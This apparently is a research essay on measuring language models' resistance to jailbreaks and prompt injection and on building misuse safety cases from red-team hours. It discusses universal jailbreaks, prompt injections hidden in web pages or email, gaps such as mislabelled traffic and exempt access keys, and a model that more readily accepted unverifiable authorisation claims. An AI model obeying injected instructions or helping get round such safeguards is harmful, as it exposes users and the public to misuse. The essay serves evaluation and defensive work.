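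With only 19 models, the data are consistent with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one. The R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to 0.67. In addition, many of the attacks were prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The agent's user is the victim of these attacks, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

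Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship. Without the four early Llama models, the target's exam score explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable it was. Part of the difference probably comes from the range of models, because a correlation usually looks weaker over a narrow range. Their targets included very small models that understand little, while the competition covered only leading ones. Their attackers were also weaker than most of the leading models, whereas the competition's attacks came from people and had already worked on at least one strong model. Greater capability may protect a model against less capable attackers but do little against experts.

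The models that Panfilov and colleagues left out are consistent with the Institute's data, since their resistance seems to have come from unusually heavy safety training. The time Davies's team needed to jailbreak a leading system rose 40-fold, which he attributes to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. He says this investment had a far larger effect than capability. His account fits the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models on sale at the same time. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of steady work on layered defences.

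A more capable model can be easier to attack if the safeguards around it stay the same. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that can converse in a language its weaker monitor can't interpret. Each improvement in the model may therefore require a better monitor to maintain the same level of protection.

Anthropic's models have not become steadily more resistant either. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that prompt injections written by professional red-teamers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Claude Mythos 5 when it used a web browser without additional safeguards. The figure for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, was 5.9%. With an updated set of safeguards, no attack succeeded against either model in any of the 129 scenarios. In this case, safeguards that the company could change in weeks affected the success rate more than the change of model did.

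In a later Anthropic report comparing models of different sizes, an automated attacker hijacked Claude Fable 5 in 9.70% of attempts on coding tasks, compared with 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less capable class. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model when its classifiers detect a risk. On a separate set of attacks, though, Anthropic found the older model did no worse than Fable 5.

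### Whether longer reasoning helps

Some models can spend more computing power on each answer by reasoning for longer. If the extra reasoning helped them recognise attacks, developers could make them more resistant to jailbreaks without retraining them.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, reports some evidence that more reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak. Forty red-teamers attacked the company's o1-preview model at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They wrote 20 effective attacks for each level, and the researchers then measured how often attacks written for one level worked on another. The model was clearly least robust at the lowest level. The requests concerned erotic and extremist content, illicit behaviour and self-harm, so the result may not apply to biology.

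*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found less encouraging results for smaller open-weight models. Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection and attempts to extract secrets. But it made the models less robust when attackers could read or influence the intermediate steps, possibly because each step is another chance to produce something harmful. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous detail, about 10% of 100-step answers would contain at least one, and about 63% of 1,000-step answers. A company can hide the steps of a hosted model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read them.

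*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that reasoning helps a model follow its safety rules when the attack resembles something from its training, which could explain the mixed results. Across several models and types of attack, extra computing power at answer time increased resistance more in models that were already resistant, and model size didn't account for the difference. If the argument is right, longer reasoning makes earlier safety training more effective but can't replace it.

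In Anthropic's June tests, the effect of extended reasoning depended heavily on the task. With extended reasoning, the success rate of prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% on coding tasks, but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser. Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. Gray Swan later discovered that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed.

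### Rare failures in a service with a billion users

A popular service receives far more requests than any tester can send. Suppose it has a billion users and one in 100,000 of them asks one dangerous question a week, or about 520,000 questions a year. If each question had a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the service would give about five harmful answers a year. A test with 1,000 questions of the same kind would have a 1% chance of revealing even one harmful answer.

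*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tries to predict such failures from a small test. The method first estimates the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer to each test query, even when p is tiny. It then applies extreme value theory to only the queries with the highest p. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like.

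The method converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. A straight line through the ten highest scores, on a logarithmic scale, gives the rate of the fall. The highest p to expect among n queries then follows

−ln(highest p) = C·n^(−d)

where the line determines the constants C and d. This has the same form as the law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts, but n counts different queries and the left-hand side describes the single most dangerous one. For example, if the highest p is one in 100,000 among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000, the formula predicts:

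| Number of queries | Highest p among them |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 360 |
| 1 million | 1 in 110 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 11 |

The method was tested on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest p among 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal-style curve to all the queries.

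Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is often tiny. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key piece of information, and its average error was only a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

The researchers never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000. That is just enough to forecast from 1,000 test queries to a million, or about two years of dangerous questions in the hypothetical service. A forecast from the same test to a billion queries would extend 1,000 times further than anyone has checked.

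The expected number of harmful answers is the number of queries times the average p, the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, so it doubles when the number of similar users doubles. The highest p also matters because people can reuse the query that has it. If one query in a million works once in 110 attempts, whoever finds it can resend it until it works or post it for others. A larger service has more people searching for such a query, but it also gives the developer more data for updating the forecast.

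### What to measure from one generation to the next

A jailbreak scaling curve measured on one model does not predict the curve for the next. The new model may be better at recognising attacks, but its developer may also have spent more or less on safeguards, and attackers will have newer models too. A forecast covering several generations of models would need separate measurements of the effect of each change.

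Current tests rarely show whether a change in attack success comes from the model or the attacker. In June, the automated attacker succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on coding tasks against Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later reported 9.70% for Fable 5, which has the same core model. Some requests in the later test went to Opus 4.8, but that model's rate in June, with extended reasoning, was 7.03%, so the rerouting alone probably doesn't explain a twentyfold rise. It is more likely that the attacker had improved, but a reader who compared only the headline numbers would think the model had become much more vulnerable.

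Testers could avoid this confusion by running both an old attack and the best current one on both the old and the new model. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, with models a year apart, the success rates would be:

| | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 31% | 12% |
| New attacker | 60% | 31% |

A developer that kept testing with its old attack would report that the success rate fell from 31% to 12%, even though someone misusing the model with up-to-date tools would have noticed no change.

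The tests also need enough attempts to reach the hard requests. In a prompt-injection benchmark that Anthropic reported in June, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time on each of three Claude models, but after 100 attempts the rates were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%. Rounding could hide differences between the single-attempt rates, because 0.05% and 0.149% both round to 0.1% but lead to about 5% and 14% after 100 independent attempts. For misuse, testers would have to repeat such measurements separately for biological, chemical and cyber requests. They would need to run each test with the classifiers on and then off to tell whether a change came from the model or from the safeguards around it. They would also need to check the jailbroken answers on long tasks, where the jailbreak tax may be largest.

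If models resist jailbreaks better when developers invest more in resistance, a forecaster would also want to know how much each developer spends on it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the computing power used for safety training might predict a model's resistance better than its exam score does, but companies rarely disclose how much they use.

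## What safety cases can claim about safeguards

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The developer can't decide this from the jailbreak success rate alone, because a rate of 5% after 100 attempts might be acceptable for fraud but far too high for biological weapons. A safety case adds an argument that the system's risk stays below a stated level. It breaks this claim into smaller ones until test results or expert judgement can support each one.

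*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that could help with a dangerous project if it had no safeguards. Its method converts the hours red-teamers spend breaking the safeguards into expected harm per year.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more expected harm than a threshold T, such as a number of deaths a year. This claim depends on three others. The assistant must add little risk except by helping novices along one known route to harm. On that route, the safeguards and the developer's response to new attacks must keep the added risk below T. The safeguards must also stay in place for as long as people can use the assistant.

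A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case counts only projects on which a person spends more than two weeks. The calculation excludes skilled groups and states, so experts have to judge separately that the assistant wouldn't help them enough to matter.

For the test, specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests like those the project would require, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. They may reword or split up the requests, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a novice could. They may also start with the easiest requests, which a real project wouldn't always allow. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The results give a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests the assistant had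 fulfilled after a given number of hours.

The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, it leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have lost to their totals. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity check. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

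An uplift model turns these results into risk. It uses a "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how much time, rather than money, people will spend before they give up. The expected harm per year is

risk = a·D·∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of projects a year, D is the average harm from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time t that people spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends that long. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant at all. (The paper's printed formula for the second case contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant. This is apparently a slip, since the text defines a separate curve.)

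Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose that someone with an unprotected assistant uses Q answers a week, and that getting r answers past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r). Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

A person who gets all the answers is as likely to succeed as they would be without safeguards, but takes longer. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only because some people give up before they get all the answers.

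The red team keeps testing after release. The developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on track to exceed T. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, a stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the example simplifies the model by assuming that people can succeed only at the end of the project. Each year 100 people start the project, and half of those still working give up every eight weeks. The project takes 40 weeks without AI, or 16 weeks if an unprotected assistant answers 60 questions. One in a hundred of those who finish carries out a large attack.

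In testing, red-teamers need an average of six hours to get each answer, so all 60 take 360 hours, or nine working weeks. They also trigger 12 bans, each of which would delay a novice by ten hours, adding three more weeks. The safeguards therefore lengthen the project from 16 weeks to 28.

| | Weeks to finish | People who persist | Attacks a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 3 | 0.03 | |
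| Assistant without safeguards | 16 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 28 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

If the threshold is 0.1 added attacks a year, the developer can release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them. The safeguards remove about three quarters of the added risk, even though anyone patient enough can still get all 60 answers.

The conclusion changes if people are more patient. If half of those still trying give up every 16 weeks instead of every eight, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.12 attacks a year, which is over the threshold. Red-team tests can't show which rate is right, because the developer estimates it by surveying experts.

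The estimate also changes if someone finds a universal jailbreak. Suppose the jailbreak takes 100 hours to develop and then gets every answer without triggering a ban. The safeguards would then add two and a half weeks instead of 12, about 20 people would finish, and the assistant would add 0.17 attacks a year. The average of six hours per answer would hide this danger if one red-teamer fulfilled all 60 requests at once while most others worked through them one by one.

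Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is still better than no model, and suggest choosing cautious values where the evidence is thin. But they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

### Which claims survive more attempts

A single successful jailbreak disproves the claim that a model cannot be jailbroken. Testing cannot establish that claim, because a run of failed attempts only puts an upper limit on the chance of success.

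The statement "We found no jailbreak in testing" omits how hard testers tried to find one, though it may well be true. Anthropic was more specific in February 2025, when it described a prototype of its classifiers as robust to thousands of hours of human red-teaming. This accurately reported the test but was a poor forecast for the version suited to everyday use, which attackers later broke with a universal jailbreak.

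A claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes can remain true after someone jailbreaks the model. If a developer claims that a novice would need more than $30,000 or six months of work, a jailbreak by a government team with greater skill and better access doesn't refute the claim, as long as the method stays private. But the chance of success rises gradually with effort, so there is no single level of effort at which a model breaks. The developer therefore has to state a probability as well as a budget, for example that a novice with $30,000 has less than a 5% chance of success.

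The rule of three shows how much testing such a claim needs. If 60 independent testers each spend as much as an attacker can and all fail, one attacker's chance of success is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. Supporting that bound therefore takes about 60 times an attacker's budget.

Published tests are far too small to support a 5% limit for a novice with $30,000. FAR.AI's 1,000 failed random attacks on each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol support that limit only for attackers who spend up to about $730. To extend it to $30,000, FAR.AI would have needed about 41,000 failed attacks in a row.

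A developer can run fewer tests if it makes each one easier for the attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which gives the red team advantages to compensate for the greater effort that a real attacker might make. For example, the team could have full knowledge of the safeguards or attack a version with looser settings. If the team still fails, the result is stronger evidence than the same number of failures without these advantages. How much stronger is a matter of judgement, because nobody has measured how many hours of a novice's work such an advantage replaces.

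### Whether the red team is good enough

The safety case assumes that red-teamers are on average more skilled than novice attackers, and at least as well equipped and motivated. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and dropping those who do much worse than the others. None of the contractors should own shares in the developer, because shareholders profit when the model goes on sale. A public reward programme brings in people with different ideas.

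But comparing the average red-teamer with the average attacker isn't enough when attackers share what they find. Even if every red-teamer is better than a typical novice, the team may still miss a jailbreak that one unusual attacker finds and posts.

Anthropic's experience suggests the choice of testers matters. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its reward programme paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 participants a month since May 2025. Yet the UK AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August edition. Anthropic aims to build an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the programme's participants combined, but such a team could still be worse than the Institute.

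The best testers don't always get access to a model before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to give the Institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. If the strongest available testers haven't tested a model, its safety case has to allow for more undiscovered jailbreaks.

### When the attack method changes

A red-team curve covers only the methods the team tried. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A curve measured before they built this system would have overstated the time an attacker needs.

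Clymer and colleagues respond to this problem with continuous testing and fast patching. Their hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered. During the test, it also patches each time a red-teamer gets three requests answered, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could otherwise finish the whole set of requests before the next daily update. The threshold is three because experts expect a novice to have no use for more than three answers a day.

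The faster a developer patches jailbreaks, the more of them a novice needs. If a novice can use three answers a day and the developer patches each jailbreak within a day, getting 60 answers takes 20 jailbreaks. If patching takes a week, three jailbreaks are enough. At 100 hours per jailbreak, the slower patching cuts the novice's work from 2,000 hours to 300. In February, Anthropic reported that it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found through its reward programme and outside red-teaming, but that the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. A safety case should use the measured delay rather than the intended one.

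A new model also needs a new test, even if the company's classifiers and rules stay the same. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse and accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, though it was less likely to ignore explicit constraints. Such differences could make a jailbreak take more or less time.

### When a universal jailbreak spreads

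A safety case would fail most suddenly if someone published a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by starting misuse projects at random times and removing the effect of the safeguards partway through. With their example settings, the estimated risk took three months to cross the threshold because projects need time to finish, so a developer that responded within one month would act before the risk crossed it.

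The delay depends on the settings, and in the invented example there is no delay. People already at work would move through the rest of the project 1.75 times as fast from the day the jailbreak appeared, because 28 weeks of work would shrink to 16. Those close to the end would finish sooner, so the added risk would jump immediately from a rate of 0.06 attacks a year to 0.12. If the developer restored the safeguards after a month, the total for the following year would be only about 0.07. Whether the developer had kept its promise would depend on whether the threshold applied to the rate on each day or to the total for the year.

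Developers also try to learn of jailbreaks before they spread. The hypothetical developer buys them on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Anthropic pays outside firms to search the public internet and the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access. As of February, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its upgraded classifiers since May 2025. It had found none in private forums either, but admitted that its searchers might not have got into the right ones.

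Anthropic originally expected that a highly effective, public universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This could reduce risk by much less than 80% to 90%, because a patient misuser could save questions for those days. Even at one day in ten, a 16-week project contains about 11 such days, so asking five or six questions on each would cover all 60 questions. The misuser would be set back mainly when an experiment failed and the next question couldn't wait.

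Monitoring can reduce how long a jailbreak works, but only if the developer acts on the results. Anthropic's 2025 plan included checking conversations after the fact with slower, more accurate classifiers. By February 2026, Anthropic had made these checks a lower priority because the results rarely led to action. It still lists such monitoring among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5. A safety case can count monitoring only to the extent that tests show how often it catches jailbreaks and how soon someone responds.

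### Poor answers, short projects and missing safeguards

Developers have also relied on the jailbreak tax. In February, Anthropic supported its assessment partly with limited tests in which most jailbreaks seemed to make answers worse. The tax shrinks as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues would count it only where someone has tested the specific model, jailbreak and task. Clymer and colleagues propose a grading method that gives poor answers a score below 1, which accounts for the tax on each jailbreak the red team finds, but a jailbreak the red team misses may have no tax.

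Safeguards that work by delaying attackers are less effective against short projects. If each answer takes six hours to get, someone who needs only one loses less than a day. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. Anthropic expects biological projects to need sustained help over months, but says it would be less confident in its safeguards if a single session were enough. thezvi thinks a single session is likely to be enough, since an attacker might be stuck on only one or a few specific problems.

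The last of the three supporting claims is that the safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. A mistake inside the company can also make the claim false. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the traffic of roughly 50,000 contractors for almost a year because, as thezvi explains, a label marked that traffic as internal. A developer can reduce this risk by sending test requests through every route to the model, as Anthropic does on three platforms, but these tests miss any route that nobody thought to include.

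Some people also have permission to use the models without these classifiers. In February, Anthropic allowed up to 10,000 exemptions at one large life sciences company and had granted a few hundred elsewhere, not counting a separate service for US officials with security clearances. It vets exempt users and checks for leaks of their access keys. If each of 10,000 keys had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would be stolen. A safety case that measures only how hard the models are to jailbreak would miss this easier way to get around the classifiers.

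### Inability arguments and red-teamed arguments

Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of misuse safety case. An inability argument is that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm, so safeguards don't matter. A red-teamed argument is that, although the model has the skills, the safeguards make them hard enough to access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses a red-teamed argument.

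Attack scaling can weaken only arguments that rely on red-teaming, because more attempts can't draw out a skill the model lacks. But an inability argument can fail when developers improve the model, or when someone finds a better way to draw out skills it already had.

Anthropic used both kinds of argument in February 2026. It argued that its safeguards were sufficient for known chemical and biological weapons. It also argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to help with new kinds of weapon, which it considers much harder to make, and described the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty.

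That second argument has become weaker. In June, Anthropic called its judgement about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it still concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a new weapon. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that this conclusion depends mostly on exercises in which people judged the model's advice and found its strategic judgement and ideas lacking. The newest automated test the review identified was from May.

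If the inability argument fails, it will be difficult to replace. The people who might build a new weapon have far larger budgets than a novice. A developer would need about $60 million of testing to show, from failed tests alone, that a group with $1 million has at most a 5% chance of success. The developer would also have to block more research. In February, Anthropic hadn't extended its classifiers to every use that might contribute to new weapons, because that could hold back useful work in the life sciences.

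Shah and colleagues acknowledge a gap in red-teamed arguments too. Testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous skill, but more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The uplift model, published a month later, is an attempt to fill this gap, largely with expert estimates.

### How developers word their claims

Since May 2025, Anthropic's standard has required safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In the accompanying report, Anthropic interpreted this more modestly, as identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use a weapon, and putting significant obstacles in their path. A significant obstacle can still be passable, so an occasional jailbreak doesn't contradict the claim. But the wording leaves the size of the obstacle undefined.

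The February 2026 risk report described the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It covered several ways to get past the safeguards, such as finding a private jailbreak, buying one or stealing the model, and gave reasons to think most of them unlikely. According to thezvi, the August report called the biological risk low, but not negligible. Without numbers, a reader can't tell how much higher "low" is than "very low".

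For cyber misuse of Fable 5, Anthropic combines the two kinds of argument. When its classifiers detect a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in cyber tests. In effect, Anthropic claims that a misuser gets only the older model's abilities. This holds for requests that the classifiers detect, so a red team has to measure how much effort it takes to avoid detection.

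In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a more detailed vocabulary in a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. The sum of these scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic may raise the result but not lower it.

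The rating depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to identify Log4Shell, a software flaw. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A jailbreak's severity score also depends on whether the method is public. A method that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for ease of discovery, while a public one gets the maximum, so a jailbreak could become more severe just because someone posted it. When Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, as it did for Fable 5.1 in September, the statement covers the jailbreaks it knows about and how widely they have spread so far. The scale does not measure the cost of finding a jailbreak.

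OpenAI comes closer to a claim about how much work a jailbreak should take. It says it aims to make universal jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra take considerable time and effort to find, but it doesn't set a number of hours or dollars. In its 2025 approach, Google DeepMind asks for an argument that the safeguards reduce risk to "adequate levels", and it also leaves the level to be set elsewhere. An outsider can't tell from any of the three formulations what result would prove it wrong.

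### What governments ask for

The US government's June 2026 demand that Anthropic block all jailbreaks of Fable 5 was precise but impossible to meet. Willison, a programmer who followed the dispute, quoted a news report on two ways to resolve it. According to the report, Anthropic could either make its models impossible to jailbreak, which might not be achievable, or change its attitude so that officials felt less dismissed. A developer can't design a test for either condition.

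The UK AI Security Institute asks for something closer to a safety case. Its published principles for evaluating safeguards have five steps. The developer first states which attacker and which kind of harm the safeguards must address, then describes the safeguards and gathers evidence, and finally justifies why the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues followed these steps, and three of the paper's six authors worked at the Institute. The principles are guidance, however, and a company that declines the Institute's tests breaks no rule.

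Anthropic recommends an industry-wide standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Developers would have to show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, partly by making a strong case that their safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". That wording makes the standard achievable, because a jailbreak that works once or for a day doesn't violate it. For models that could help create new weapons, the standard also covers well-resourced groups.

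In the same report, Anthropic judged that it met its own standard for known weapons. An independent reviewer could check such a judgement, but thezvi notes that the trust that has the authority to request an outside review of the August report had not requested one.

### A claim with a budget attached

A regulator could ask developers to state their claims so that testers can check them. Each claim would specify the attacker, the attack budget, the requests, the attack methods, the time window and the uncertainty. The right-hand column gives an invented example.

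| Element | Vague wording | Wording that testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Malicious users | One novice with no training in the field or in jailbreaking |
| Attack budget | Considerable effort | Up to $30,000, 200 hours and 20 accounts |
| Requests | Dangerous questions | At least 50 of 60 fixed requests, each with an answer at least half as useful as an unprotected model's |
| Attack methods | Known jailbreaks | Anything public on the test date, plus whatever the testers can develop within the budget |
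| Time window | None | Six months after release |
| Uncertainty | Low risk | Less than a 5% chance of success, with 95% confidence |

To support this claim with failed attempts alone, the developer would need about 60 testers like the novice, each with the full budget, and all of them would have to fail. Their work would take up to 12,000 hours and $1.8 million in expenses. A leading AI company can afford that for its most dangerous domain. It could use fewer, more skilled testers, but it would then have to explain how many novices each one replaces.

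The budget should include the number of accounts because bans may stop an attacker who still has money and time. The threshold of 50 requests also matters, because an attacker who needs only one answer is much more likely to succeed. A developer that expects such attackers needs a second claim for single requests, probably with a much smaller budget.

The developer should also state when the claim expires. The six months would end early if someone published a universal jailbreak that the developer couldn't quickly fix, if the developer changed the model or weakened its classifiers, or if testers found a method that took much less effort. The 95% confidence covers only chance variation among attackers like the testers. For the possibility that someone invents a different attack, the developer can offer only a judgement and a promise to keep testing.

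Even a well-supported claim of this kind covers only access to answers. To say how many attacks the safeguards prevent, the developer must also estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much the answers will help them, with a range for each. In the invented example, doubling people's patience raised the added risk from 0.06 to 0.12 attacks a year, although the red-team results stayed the same.
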